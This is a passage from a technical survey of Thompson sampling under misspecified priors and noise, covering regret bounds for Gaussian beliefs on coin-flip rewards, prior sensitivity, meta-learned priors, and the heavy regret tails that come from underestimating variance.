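The bound's learning and blurred-target terms are the same ones this method gives when rewards really are Gaussian. The assumed variance affects the learning term through Γ but doesn't appear in the mismatch term.

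### Splitting the regret

The proof starts by writing the real expected regret of one round as a sum of three differences:

- the imagined value of the best arm minus the imagined value of the arm played, which Liu and colleagues call the imaginary regret
- the real value of the best arm minus its imagined value
- the imagined value of the arm played minus its real value

In the first round of the example, these terms are 0.49, −0.36 and 0. They add up to 0.13, the actual average loss from choosing between the two coins at random. Optimism ensures that the difference between the real and imagined values of the best arm is never positive, so the proof can drop it.

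The proof must still limit how far the learner overrates the arms it plays. If imagined rewards were also 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality would bound the gap between the real and imagined expected reward in one round by √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two reward distributions given the history. The divergences from all the rounds add up to at most the divergence between the two distributions of whole histories. That is at most KL(θ, θ̃), because the same process turns success rates into histories in both cases, and processing cannot increase KL divergence. This limit on the total divergence does not depend on the number of rounds, T. The per-round bounds have the largest sum when the divergence is spread evenly over the rounds, and that sum is proportional to √T.

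Imagined rewards are continuous, though, and the divergence between a coin flip and a normal distribution is infinite. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by introducing a third, auxiliary set of rewards. When an imagined mean lies between 0 and 1, the auxiliary reward is a coin flip with that success rate. Otherwise it is the constant 2γ. The factor γ appears in the theorem because these rewards can be as large as 2γ instead of 1.

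### Why surprising rewards do no harm

The imaginary regret is hard to bound because the learner computes it from real data, while the information argument assumes that the data come from the imagined environment. With most models, data that are unlikely under the model can leave the learner more uncertain than before. For example, a Beta(10, 1) belief has a variance of 0.0069, and one tail turns it into Beta(10, 2), with a variance of 0.0107. A long enough series of unlikely outcomes could keep such a learner exploring for much longer than its model predicts.

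Gaussian beliefs rule this out, because their covariance does not depend on the rewards. After 100 flips of a coin in the example, the learner has gained ½ · ln(1 + 100 · 0.75/3) ≈ 1.6 nats of information about the coin's mean, however many flips landed heads.

So the information that the learner imagines gaining in a round equals the decrease in what it has left to learn, even when the actual rewards are Bernoulli. These decreases sum to at most the information in the target at the start. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then limits the imaginary regret to √(I · Γ · T) + εT. This half of the proof would work for any reward distribution, since the Bernoulli assumption matters only for the mismatch term.

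### A gap in the proof

The auxiliary rewards must look at least as good as the imagined ones after every real history. To show this, the published proof wrongly treats an auxiliary history of 0s and 1s as equivalent to an identical imagined history, with the same posterior for θ̃. An auxiliary reward of 0 or 1 almost surely comes from the coin-flip step, so it shows that the mean lies between 0 and 1, and the correct update uses a Bernoulli likelihood.

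In the example, the imagined posterior mean for a coin after one tail is 0.40, but the auxiliary one is 0.34. Once each coin has landed tails once, the auxiliary rewards look worse than the imagined ones, and the required inequality fails. The argument for the theorem's mismatch term is therefore incomplete, though the theorem may still be true.

When the learner's prior treats the arms as independent, a direct calculation can replace that term. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let w = σ²/σ₀² be the number of plays that the prior is worth. After n plays of an arm with total reward S, the posterior mean exceeds the true rate θ by

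( S − nθ + w(μ₀ − θ) ) / (n + w).

The expected absolute value of S − nθ is at most √n/2, because the variance of a Bernoulli reward never exceeds 1/4. Each arm reaches each value of n at most once, whatever rule the learner uses to choose arms. Summing over n up to T therefore limits the total overrating to about √T per arm, plus a prior effect that grows like w · ln T.

In the example, this is at most about 230 over 10,000 rounds, similar in size to the term it replaces. It holds for every true prior. The overall √(T ln T) rate therefore still holds for independent arms despite the gap, if the learner is optimistic. The calculation does not extend to correlated priors, where one arm's rewards change the estimate for another.

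### What it gives for Thompson sampling

To apply the theorem, one needs the algorithm's information ratio in the imagined environment. Liu and colleagues show that for Gaussian Thompson sampling it is at most 2Aσ², with a tolerance of δ · √(A · σ₀²), where σ₀² is the largest prior variance of any arm. Choosing δ² = A/T balances the cost of learning against the tolerance. For T greater than A, the result is

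R(T) ≤ σA · √(T · ln(T/A)) + A · √(σ₀² · T) + γ · √(2 · KL(θ, θ̃) · T).

For fixed variances, this bound is of order A√(T ln T). The same bound holds for information-directed sampling, which chooses its action probabilities in each round to minimize the imagined information ratio.

A learner with the correct model can do better. Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that correctly specified Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(AT) for any prior. They also showed that, for some prior, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(AT)/20. The Gaussian bound is therefore worse than the optimal order, √(AT), by a factor of √(A ln T), which is about 4 for two arms over 10,000 rounds and 37 for a hundred arms over a million rounds.

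Liu and colleagues leave open whether Gaussian beliefs actually increase regret by this factor or whether the factor comes from their method of analysis. For independent arms, most of it comes from the analysis. Agrawal and Goyal's √(AT ln A) bound for the unit-variance Gaussian learner holds for every set of Bernoulli arms, so it also holds on average over any true prior. It requires neither optimism nor a finite KL divergence. However, Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers other algorithms and allows correlated beliefs.

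### The bound in numbers

The example was chosen to satisfy a condition that Liu and colleagues prove is sufficient for optimism. The divergence between the priors is 0.934 nats per coin, or 1.87 for the two together. The paper's general limit on γ is 2|μ₀| + 1, which is 2 here. The table lists each part of the bound and the regret of a learner that chooses a coin at random each round.

| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
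|---|---|---|
| Cost of learning | 1,010 | 12,500 |
| Cost of the blurred target | 170 | 1,700 |
| Cost of the mismatch | 390 | 3,900 |
| Total bound | 1,570 | 18,100 |
| Random play | 1,290 | 128,600 |

At 10,000 rounds, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner beats random play, because the bound falls below the random player's regret only after about 15,400 rounds. At a million rounds, the bound is about a seventh of the random player's regret.

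Two changes tighten the bound in this case. First, the learner's posterior mean is a weighted average of 0.5 and the observed share of heads, so it can never exceed 1. Setting γ = 1 lowers the totals to about 1,380 and 16,200. Second, the mismatch term can be dropped. After S heads in n flips, the Gaussian posterior mean is (2 + S)/(4 + n), which is also the posterior mean under the true Beta(2, 2) prior, so the learner never overrates an arm relative to the correct Bayesian estimate. That leaves about 1,180 and 14,300, and these figures don't depend on the incomplete step in the proof. The bound now falls below the regret of random play after about 8,300 rounds.

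Even so, the bound is probably far above the actual regret. For σ² = 3 and a gap of Δ, the long-run formula from the previous section gives a regret of 6 · ln T / Δ. Alternating between the coins would lose ΔT/2. If we take the smaller of the two for each pair of coins and average over the true prior, we get a rough regret estimate of 230 at 10,000 rounds and 760 at a million.

Much of the difference from bounds for a correct model comes from the choice of learning target. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) restates one such bound, √(AT ln A / 2), which is 83 for this example at 10,000 rounds. In that analysis, the learner only needs to identify the best arm, which takes at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The Gaussian analysis counts the information needed to learn both means in detail, which is 8.5 nats. It also uses an information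 ratio of up to 12, compared with at most 1 in the analysis for a correct model.

Liu and colleagues cannot simply switch to the smaller target, the identity of the best arm. That identity is not normally distributed, and the information a flip gives about it depends on the result, so the step that makes surprising rewards harmless would no longer work.

### When is the learner optimistic enough?

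Optimism is a condition on the learner's average beliefs over a whole run, so it is difficult to check directly. The sufficient condition is easier to use. It asks for independent arms with true priors Beta(α, β), where α + β is at least 3, and for a learner with

- an assumed variance σ² of at least 3
- a diagonal Σ₀, with a prior variance of at least σ²/(α + β) for each arm
- a prior mean of at least α/σ² times the prior variance.

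Together, these requirements ensure that the learner's posterior mean is at least as high as the correct one and that its posterior is wide enough. With σ² = 3 and Beta(2, 2), the smallest allowed values are a prior variance of 0.75 and a prior mean of 0.5, as in the example.

The first requirement makes the learner play inferior arms more often. An assumed variance of 3 is 12 times the largest variance that a 0-or-1 reward can have, and in the long run the learner plays an inferior arm three times as often as one that assumes unit variance. For the original coins, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 600 · ln T flips of coin B, or about 5,500 in 10,000 rounds. Alternating between the coins would give 5,000, so the formula shows no gain over that many rounds. Liu and colleagues say their result justifies "sufficiently diffuse" Gaussian beliefs, meaning ones with large variances. Their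 proof needs beliefs this diffuse, but that does not show that a smaller assumed variance would fail.

The condition also excludes the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which has α + β = 2. This seems to be a result of the method of proof. Suppose the learner uses σ² = 3, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1.5, so that its posterior mean is (1 + S)/(2 + n), as under a uniform prior. The normal density is then higher than the beta density in both tails and lower in the middle, before any data and after every possible history. Because the means are equal, this pattern implies that the expected maximum over independent arms is at least as large under the normal beliefs. The learner is therefore optimistic for uniform priors too, although the published lemma does not cover them.

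The paper's only worked condition for optimism requires independent arms. This is a more serious omission, because sharing information between arms is the main practical reason to use Gaussian beliefs. The theorem allows correlated arms, and the paper bounds γ for some correlated priors. For example, γ is at most 1 for the two coins with a prior correlation of 0.5 and prior means of 0. But anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a learner that shares information has to establish optimism in some other way.

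### True priors made of point masses

The mismatch term can be infinite even when nothing goes wrong with the learner. Suppose the mint makes only coins with rates of exactly 0.5 or 0.6. A normal prior gives each of those values probability zero, so KL(θ, θ̃) is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The same happens for any single fixed problem. In these cases the learner's posterior means still converge to the true rates, and for independent arms the direct calculation above limits the overrating to the usual √T rate.

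Cai and colleagues take a different approach to the same difficulty. They study learners that predict an arm's future rewards with a sequence model, then fill in the rewards they have not seen and choose the arm that looks best in the completed data. Thompson sampling with a wrong prior is a special case. Their bound measures the divergence between the real and predicted sequences of rewards, which can be finite even when the divergence between priors is not. If D is this divergence for one arm over T rounds, the regret of Thompson sampling on rewards between 0 and 1 is at most

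√(AT ln A / 2) + T · √(A · D / 2).

Because the bound does not assume optimism, it includes a penalty that grows in proportion to T. Without optimism, the learner may underrate the best arm in every round, and those errors can keep adding up. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the regret per round stays constant because the learner never pulls an arm that its model rules out, and so never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

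For the mint with two kinds of coin and a learner with a uniform prior, D is only about 2 nats over 1,000 rounds, although the divergence between priors is infinite. The resulting penalty is 1.4 per round, but the learner cannot lose more than 0.1 per round on these coins, so the bound is useless here. It becomes informative only when the model predicts whole sequences almost perfectly. It also does not help with Gaussian beliefs about coins, because a normal likelihood gives probability zero to every exact sequence of 0s and 1s, which makes D infinite whatever the prior.

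## Priors that misjudge the arms

A learner with the right likelihood can still lose heavily because of its prior. The earlier learner starts coin A at Beta(30, 70), although the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose it is also given coin B's true rate, 0.5. It flips A only when a draw from Beta(30, 70) exceeds 0.5, which happens about once in 43,000 rounds. Each flip of B loses 0.1 in expected reward compared with flipping A, so the learner loses about 4,300 on average before it first flips A. After ten flips of A with six heads, it still flips A only about once in 8,400 rounds.

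The prior therefore delays the flips that would correct it. Cai and colleagues say this is why a bad prior can do lasting damage here, whereas in ordinary statistics its influence usually fades as data accumulate. The likelihood is correct in nearly every example below, but not in Liu and colleagues' theorem on Gaussian beliefs.

### The loss over a short task

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the reward that Thompson sampling can lose by using the wrong prior. They measure the error in the prior by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

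TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

Suppose a mint makes coins whose rates follow Beta(2, 2), and the learner assumes a uniform prior. The two priors disagree most about whether the rate lies between 0.21 and 0.79. The probability that it does is 0.77 under Beta(2, 2) and 0.58 under the uniform prior, so the total variation distance between the priors is 0.19.

Let ε be this distance for the whole prior, covering all the arms. Over a task of H rounds, the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from the expected total with the true prior by at most

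2 · H² · ε · (range of the mean rewards).

The range is the largest gap between the best and worst arms in any problem that the true prior allows, so it is at most 1 for coins. The number of arms does not appear, and the priors can have any shape.

For coins, the bound is only informative when ε is below 1/(2H), because no learner can lose more than H in H rounds. ε must therefore be below 0.05 for a ten-round task and below 0.0005 for a thousand rounds. If the learner has the uniform prior for one coin and the right prior for the other, the bound already exceeds the largest possible loss at three rounds. The bound is therefore of little use outside priors that are almost right, including for the ordinary mistakes that come from picking a convenient prior.

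#### Why the horizon is squared

The proof compares two learners on the same arms, one with the true prior and one with the wrong prior. It uses a coupling, in which the learners share random numbers so that they choose the same arm as often as their action probabilities allow. Until their choices differ, both learners have seen the same data.

Two Thompson samplers with different priors can be coupled so that they choose the same arm as often as possible. In any round, the probability that they choose different arms is then the total variation distance between their action probabilities. Each sampler chooses its arm from a single posterior draw, so this distance cannot exceed the total variation distance between their posteriors.

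Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if two priors differ by ε, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, although the difference can be much larger after particular outcomes. Suppose that 1% of the mint's coins have a rate of 0.9 and the rest have a rate of 0.5, but the learner thinks every coin has a rate of 0.5. The priors differ by 0.01. After ten heads in a row, the correct probability that the coin has the higher rate is 0.78, while the learner's is still 0, so the posteriors differ by 0.78. But ten heads in a row are rare, and averaged over all possible results of ten flips, the difference is still exactly 0.01.

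The chance of a split during the task is therefore at most 2Hε. A split can change the reward by at most its range in each of the H rounds, and multiplying that total by the chance of a split gives the bound. The bound limits the difference in both directions. This matters because Thompson sampling is not the best possible policy even when its prior is right, so it sometimes earns more with a wrong prior than with the true one.

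Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the factor of H² is unavoidable in the worst case. When there are many more arms than rounds and ε is far below 1/H, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about H²ε/2. The following example produces a loss of this size, though it is not their published construction.

In one example, one of 100,000 numbered arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra arm pays a tiny amount that encodes the number of the winning arm. In one problem out of 1,000, however, the extra arm pays 1 and all the numbered arms pay nothing. A learner with the correct prior tries the extra arm in about one round in 1,000, because that is the probability that this arm is best. After trying it, the learner almost always knows the winning number and earns 1 in every remaining round. A learner whose prior leaves out the rare case never tries the extra arm, so it has to try the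 numbered arms one by one until it finds the winner.

The two priors differ by only 0.001. Over 100 rounds, the learner with the correct prior earns about 5 more, compared with an upper bound of 20. Each round is another chance to find the code, and the benefit of finding it lasts for the rest of the task, so the difference in reward grows with the square of the task's length.

#### Measuring the error by KL divergence

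Cai and colleagues' regret bound includes a penalty for wrong predictions. If only the prior is wrong, the divergence between the real and predicted reward sequences is at most the KL divergence between the priors, however long the sequences are. The penalty per round therefore has an upper limit that does not grow with the horizon.

Suppose coin B's rate is 0.5 and coin A's is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, but the learner's prior gives 0.6 a probability of 0.51. The total variation distance between the two priors is 0.01, and the KL divergence is 0.0002. Over 100 rounds, Cai and colleagues' penalty is 1, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' bound is 20, twice the most the learner could lose on these coins. But Cai and colleagues add their penalty to a general bound on regret, which is 8.3 here, so the penalty alone does not limit how far the learner falls behind one with the correct prior.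 Simchowitz and colleagues' bound does.

### Estimating the prior from earlier tasks

The interest in tiny errors in the prior comes from meta-learning, in which a learner uses earlier tasks to do better on later, related ones. A news site, for example, may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves, which is too few to correct a bad prior. It can instead use thousands of past visits to estimate a good prior.

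For coins with independent Beta priors, the estimate needs at least two flips of the same coin within a task. A single flip of a new coin lands heads half the time under both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50), so it can't show how much coins differ. Two flips of the same coin match with probability 0.67 under Beta(1, 1) and about 0.5 under Beta(50, 50).

Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of past tasks needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε². To keep the guaranteed loss per task below a fixed amount, ε must shrink like 1/H², where H is the length of a task. The number of past tasks in this guarantee therefore grows like H⁴, so doubling H multiplies it by 16. It also grows with the number of arms, roughly as the square for independent coins and as the fourth power for Gaussian priors with unknown correlations.

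One experiment tested learning the prior from past tasks, using six arms with Gaussian rewards and tasks of ten rounds. The true prior had two groups of three highly correlated arms. One learner assumed independent standard normal priors, a second estimated the prior means but treated the arms as independent, and a third estimated both the means and the correlations. The two learners that used past tasks soon beat the one with the fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the learner that estimated correlations performed about as well as one given the true prior, not counting the reward lost during exploration. The learner that estimated only the means levelled off well below that. The learning curves somewhat overstate the performance of both, because each point uses the best amount of exploration chosen in hindsight.

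Getting each arm's prior mean right is not enough when the arms are related. In a ten-round task with six arms, a learner has to infer much of what it can know about each arm from the others.

### When the true model has little prior weight

Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li, in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2016), studied two arms and a prior over a finite list of possible models. As Cai and colleagues restate the result, regret with a bad prior is of order √(T/ρ), where ρ is the prior probability of the true model.

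A rough calculation explains the formula. Suppose coin B's rate is 0.5 and coin A's is either 0.5 + Δ or 0.5 − Δ. The higher value is true, but the learner assigns it a probability of only ρ and so at first flips A in a fraction ρ of the rounds. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² flips of A to tell the two values apart, which takes about 1/(ρΔ²) rounds. At a loss of Δ per round, the total loss is about 1/(ρΔ). The loss also cannot exceed ΔT. These two limits are equal when Δ = 1/√(ρT), which gives a loss of √(T/ρ).

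With ρ = 0.01 and T = 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 1,000, and the hardest gap is 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, it gives about 140. Once ρ falls below 1/T, the formula exceeds T and no longer limits anything.

Cai and colleagues' example of a constant loss per round belongs to this regime. Its prior gives risky arms only a 1/T² chance of being good. In a version with illustrative numbers, a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm always gives 0.9 in half of all problems and 0.1 in the other half, but the prior puts its chance of being good at 1/T².

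In a run of 1,000 rounds, the learner tries the risky arm with probability one in a million per round. Playing the safe arm gives no information about the risky one, so this probability never changes, and the chance of even one try during the run is at most 1 in 1,000. When the risky arm is good, the learner loses 0.4 in almost every round, so its Bayesian regret is about 200. In a run of a million rounds with the matching prior, the regret is about 200,000. The chance that the learner ever tries the risky arm falls to one in a million.

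Over T rounds, the KL divergence between the true and assumed priors is ln(T/2), which is 6.2 nats at 1,000 rounds and 13.1 at a million. The learner never improves, even though the divergence grows slowly.

The same behaviour is useful when the prior is right. In a run of T rounds, an arm with less than a 1/T chance of being best gets less than one play on average, so the learner can skip most of a long list of bad options. Suppose there are 1,000 articles and 10,000 visits, and the headlines rule out all but 20 articles. Taking this into account lowers Cai and colleagues' regret bound from about 5,900 to about 1,800.

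Bubeck and Liu found an even larger benefit when the learner knows the means of two arms but not which arm has which. If the means differ by Δ and the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a unit-variance normal distribution, regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long the run. Their general bound for correct priors also covers priors that give some arms almost no chance. The constant loss on the risky arm therefore comes from the prior's mismatch with the truth, not from its confidence.

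### Uninformative priors that fail

Even priors meant to express as little opinion as possible can fail. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) shows this for the Jeffreys prior and the reference prior when rewards are normal and the learner knows neither their mean nor their variance. The Jeffreys prior gives the same inferences however the parameters are expressed, and the reference prior is designed to let the data have as much influence as possible.

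The priors have density proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), where σ² is the unknown noise variance of an arm. A smaller α puts more weight on large variances. The prior is uniform over the variance when α = −1, the reference prior when α = 0, and the Jeffreys prior when α = 1/2.

For every α below 0, Thompson sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret. With unit noise and a gap of 0.5, it plays the worse arm about 9 · ln T times, compared with 8 · ln T for a learner that knows the variance. At α = 0, regret is higher than the optimum when the worse arm's rewards have little noise. For α above 0, expected regret grows like a power of T.

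The failure occurs when the best arm's early rewards are both low and close together. The low rewards make the learner underestimate the arm's value, and their small spread makes it underestimate the noise, so it becomes far too confident in its low estimate. Suppose the other arm is known to be worth 0, and the best arm's first five rewards average −0.5 with a spread of about 0.1. The table gives the average wait before the learner tries the best arm again.

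| Prior | α | Rounds until next try | Long-run expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over variance | −1 | 100 | optimal |
| Uniform over standard deviation | −1/2 | 620 | optimal |
| Reference | 0 | 3,600 | can miss the optimum |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 20,000 | grows like a power of T |

If the best arm's true mean is 0.5 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, five rewards this low and this tightly bunched occur in about 4 runs out of a million. The expected regret stays low only if this probability falls fast enough to offset the growth in the wait.

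Let s be the sum of squared deviations of the first n rewards from their average. For small s, its probability density is proportional to s^((n−3)/2), while the wait grows like s^(−(n−1)/2−α). Their product is s^(−1−α), which does not depend on n. The integral of this product near s = 0 is finite only when α is negative.

Because n cancels, no fixed number of opening plays removes the problem, though more plays make it milder. Honda and Takemura's proof implies that with the Jeffreys prior and n opening plays per arm, expected regret grows at least like T^(1/n), which is √T for the two opening plays their algorithm uses in this case.

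Honda and Takemura do not conclude that these priors are bad in general. The high average loss comes from very large losses in a small fraction of runs, and the learner does well in the rest. Someone who runs thousands of small experiments might accept that risk more readily than someone who runs a single important one.

The problem also depends on the learner estimating the variance. With Bernoulli rewards, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal under both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior. A few similar rewards cannot make a Gaussian learner overconfident if it assumes a fixed variance, although it can be overconfident from the start if that variance is too small.

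### What a wide prior costs

The usual practical advice is to make the prior wide. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) note that the standard guarantees for fixed problems rely on diffuse priors, which make the learner explore every arm enough. A wide prior also leads to extra exploration at the start, and older bounds suggested that the resulting loss might keep growing.

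Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, show that it does not. In their setting, each action has a list of d features, and its mean reward is the sum of those features weighted by d unknown coefficients. The coefficients have a normal prior, and each reward has normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let r be the largest length of any action's feature vector, and V the sum of the prior variances of the coefficients. Up to logarithmic factors, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most of order

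σd√T + dr√V.

The term with √V, which reflects the prior's width, adds a fixed amount of regret that Zhu and colleagues call burn-in. Only the other term grows with T. In an earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür, √V multiplied √T.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the long-run part is 1,000 for ten coefficients, σ = r = 1 and 10,000 rounds. Burn-in is about 32 if each coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 1, and 3,200 if the standard deviation is 100. The earlier formula gives about 316,000 for the wider prior. At a million rounds with the wider prior, the long-run part is 10,000, burn-in is still 3,200, and the earlier formula gives 3.2 million.

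The proof separates the rounds by how uncertain the learner is about the action it takes. If that uncertainty is much larger than the noise, a single reward removes most of it. The learner can be uncertain in only d independent directions, so these high-regret rounds soon run out. In the remaining rounds the noise matters more than the prior, and the usual √T argument applies.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that for a broad class of wide priors, every algorithm must incur burn-in regret of about this size. For example, no algorithm can avoid it if all the coefficients have the same prior variance and the task lasts at least d rounds.

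All of this assumes that the prior is correct. Early mistakes during burn-in can lose a lot of reward in this setting because the coefficients do vary as widely as the prior implies. The theorem does not cover a learner whose prior is wider than the true distribution of the coefficients.

When the arms are separate coins, an overly wide prior does little harm. Suppose a Gaussian learner gives each coin's mean a prior variance of 100 and assumes a noise variance of 1. After one flip, the posterior variance is 1/(1/100 + 1), or about 0.99. With a prior variance of a million, it would be almost exactly 1. Extra width therefore pushes the learner to flip each coin once and has almost no effect after that. Each flip loses at most 1 in reward, so even a very wide prior adds at most about one lost reward per arm.

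A learner with wide, independent priors loses little when choosing between two coins, but a lot when choosing from a long list. With 1,000 articles and 500 visitors, it shows almost every visitor an article it has never tried, so it has little chance to use what it has learned. A prior based on the headlines would have to be very inaccurate to do worse.

### The horizon and the prior's support

Some of these results suggest that the prior hardly matters, and others that a small error in it can ruin the learner's performance. Both can be true because, as Cai and colleagues explain, the classical guarantees are for a fixed problem and prior as the run gets longer, while the pessimistic results use a new worst-case problem for each horizon. For example, giving the risky arm a chance of 1/T² means using a different prior at 1,000 rounds than at a million.

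If that chance instead stays fixed at one in a million and the risky arm is good, the learner first tries the arm after a million rounds on average and has lost about 400,000 by then. One play reveals the arm's reward, and regret stops growing. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the learner almost certainly loses 0.4 in every round, but over 100 million rounds its average loss is about 0.004 per round. The average loss per round depends on how the length of the run compares with 1/ρ, where ρ is the prior probability of the truth.

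If ρ is exactly zero, the truth lies outside the prior's support, the set of values it allows, and the learner never tries the risky arm, however long the run. Simchowitz and colleagues say a prior has a "grain of truth" when its support includes the truth, and note that even a vanishingly small grain is enough for very long runs. Such a small grain does not protect the learner over the ten rounds of a typical visit to a news site, where the prior has to be nearly right or wide enough for the learner to try the arms that matter.

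A grain of truth in the prior does not guarantee logarithmic regret either. The Jeffreys prior in Honda and Takemura's model gives positive density to every mean and every variance, and the learner eventually returns to the best arm. But a few unlucky rewards can make the posterior far more concentrated than the prior, and the learner can then take so long to return that these runs dominate the average regret.

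## Assumed noise that is too small

A Gaussian learner that doesn't estimate the noise from its own rewards needs someone to choose a fixed σ². If that value is too small, the learner is overconfident in every run.

Suppose a Gaussian learner with a very wide prior assumes σ² = 0.1 for coins A and B, whose real variances are 0.24 and 0.25. In about one run in 3,300, coin A lands heads only once in its first 12 flips. The learner's posterior for A's rate then has a mean of about 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If its posterior for B is already concentrated near 0.5, a draw for A must land 4.6 standard deviations above its mean to beat B. Such a draw takes about 400,000 rounds on average, and the learner loses about 40,000 in expected reward over that time.

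After the same 12 flips, a Beta learner with a flat prior would wait about 590 rounds, and a Gaussian learner with σ² = 1/4 about 510. Averaged over all runs, this one unlucky start adds about 12 to the regret of the learner with σ² = 0.1. Other unlucky starts add more, and some last much longer.

### How often a run goes badly wrong

Expected regret is an average over runs, so a small loss in every run and a huge loss in a few runs can give the same value. The upper tail of the regret distribution separates these cases because it gives the probability of each large loss. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) worked out how this tail depends on the assumed noise.

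Take two arms with normal rewards of true variance σ₀², and let N be the number of plays of the worse arm in T rounds. If the learner assumes a variance of σ², then

P(N > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²)

for x between slightly more than ln T and almost T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out factors that change more slowly than any power of x.

The effect on expected regret follows from setting x close to T. The learner plays the worse arm almost all the time in a fraction of runs of roughly T^(−σ²/σ₀²), and each of those runs loses an amount proportional to T. If the true variance is larger than the assumed one, expected regret therefore grows at least about as fast as

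T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²).

The table gives the results for several sizes of error. The middle column shows only the rough size of the probability at 10,000 rounds, calculated from the power law.

| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Runs spent mostly on the worse arm | Expected regret grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | ln T |
| 1.5 | 1 in 460 | T^0.33 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | T^0.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | T^0.75 |

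Even a small error changes regret growth from logarithmic to polynomial. If the assumed standard deviation is 10% too low, the ratio σ²/σ₀² is 0.81 and regret grows roughly as T^0.19. The gap between the arms does not affect the exponent.

Fan and Glynn prove this for KL-UCB, an algorithm that makes no random draws. For each arm, KL-UCB computes the highest mean that is still reasonably compatible with the data, and it plays the arm for which this value is largest. With a Gaussian model and n plays of an arm, the value in round t is

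sample mean + σ · √(2 ln t / n).

The value for a neglected arm rises slowly with t until the algorithm tries the arm again. If the arm's sample mean is d below the other arm's, the algorithm returns to it after about exp(nd²/2σ²) rounds. A Gaussian Thompson sampler waits about as long, and Fan and Glynn say the same result holds for it.

#### No margin even with the right model

When the assumed variance is correct, the tail of the regret distribution falls like 1/x. Fan and Glynn show that this holds for every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound for normal rewards with known variance, including Thompson sampling. If the tail fell more slowly, like x^(−0.9), expected regret would grow like a power of T. Algorithms tuned to minimise expected regret therefore explore just enough to keep it logarithmic under the assumed variance, which is too little if the noise is larger.

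The 1/x tail also makes regret vary widely across runs. The average regret grows only like ln T, but the average squared regret grows almost as fast as T, so the standard deviation over all runs grows nearly as fast as √T. Among typical runs the spread is much smaller, of order √(ln T).

A small assumed variance looks good in those typical runs. By Fan and Glynn's formula for typical behaviour, a learner with σ² = 0.1 flips coin B about 20 · ln T times, compared with 50 · ln T times for σ² = 1/4. Someone who tuned σ² on a few dozen simulated runs would probably pick the smaller value, because the problem appears in so few runs.

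### Why the best arm's bad luck matters most

A learner can get stuck on the worse arm by underrating the best arm or by overrating the worse one. The learner corrects the second mistake because it keeps playing the arm it overrates. For the mistake to last through most of a run, the worse arm would have to give unusually high rewards in a large share of all T rounds, and the probability of that falls exponentially in T.

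If the learner underrates the best arm, it stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake. On the order of ln T bad rewards are enough to stop it from choosing that arm for the rest of the run. The probability of that many bad rewards falls exponentially in ln T, so it is a power of T. Fan and Glynn confirm that among runs with very large regret, the worse arm's average reward is still close to its true mean, so the best arm must have been underrated.

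#### The change of measure

The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one in which the arm that was best is bad. Suppose arm A has mean 0.1, arm B has mean 0, the true noise variance is 1 and the learner assumes it is 0.5. In the imaginary problem, A has mean −1 and nothing else changes.

B is the better arm in the imaginary problem, so the learner plays it almost all the time. The formula for typical behaviour gives about 2 · 0.5 · ln T / 1² = ln T plays of A, or about 14 in a million rounds.

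The same sequence of plays and rewards could also occur in the real problem, but it would be less probable. B's rewards have the same distribution in both problems, and so do the learner's choices, given what it has seen. Only A's 14 or so rewards change the sequence's probability. On average, each reduces the log probability by the KL divergence between the two versions of A, which is (0.1 + 1)²/2 = 0.605. The total reduction is 0.605 · ln T.

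The probability of neglecting A for almost the whole run in the real problem is therefore at least about T^(−0.605), or 1 in 4,300 for a million rounds. This is a lower bound because it counts only one way of being unlucky. An imaginary mean of −3 gives a better bound. The learner then needs to play A only once or twice before giving up on it, and the exponent is 0.5 · (3.1/3)² = 0.53. For an imaginary mean of m, the exponent is

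(σ²/σ₀²) · ((0.1 − m)/(0 − m))².

As m falls, the squared ratio approaches 1 and the exponent approaches σ²/σ₀² = 0.5. With normal rewards, the most likely cause of a disastrous run is therefore a few extremely low rewards.

The argument for the lower bound on the tail assumes only that the algorithm chooses based on past data and that its typical number of plays follows the known formula. Gaussian Thompson sampling meets both conditions, so the bound applies to it. Fan and Glynn's proof of the matching upper bound, as written, uses properties of KL-UCB's index. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends such upper bounds to a version of KL-UCB for much broader classes of rewards, but leaves the fragility of Thompson sampling for future work.

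With more than two arms, the second-best arm determines the tail. For the learner to get stuck on the third-best arm, both better arms must have independently returned unusually low rewards. If all arms have the same normal noise, this doubles the exponent to 2σ²/σ₀².

### Simulated tails

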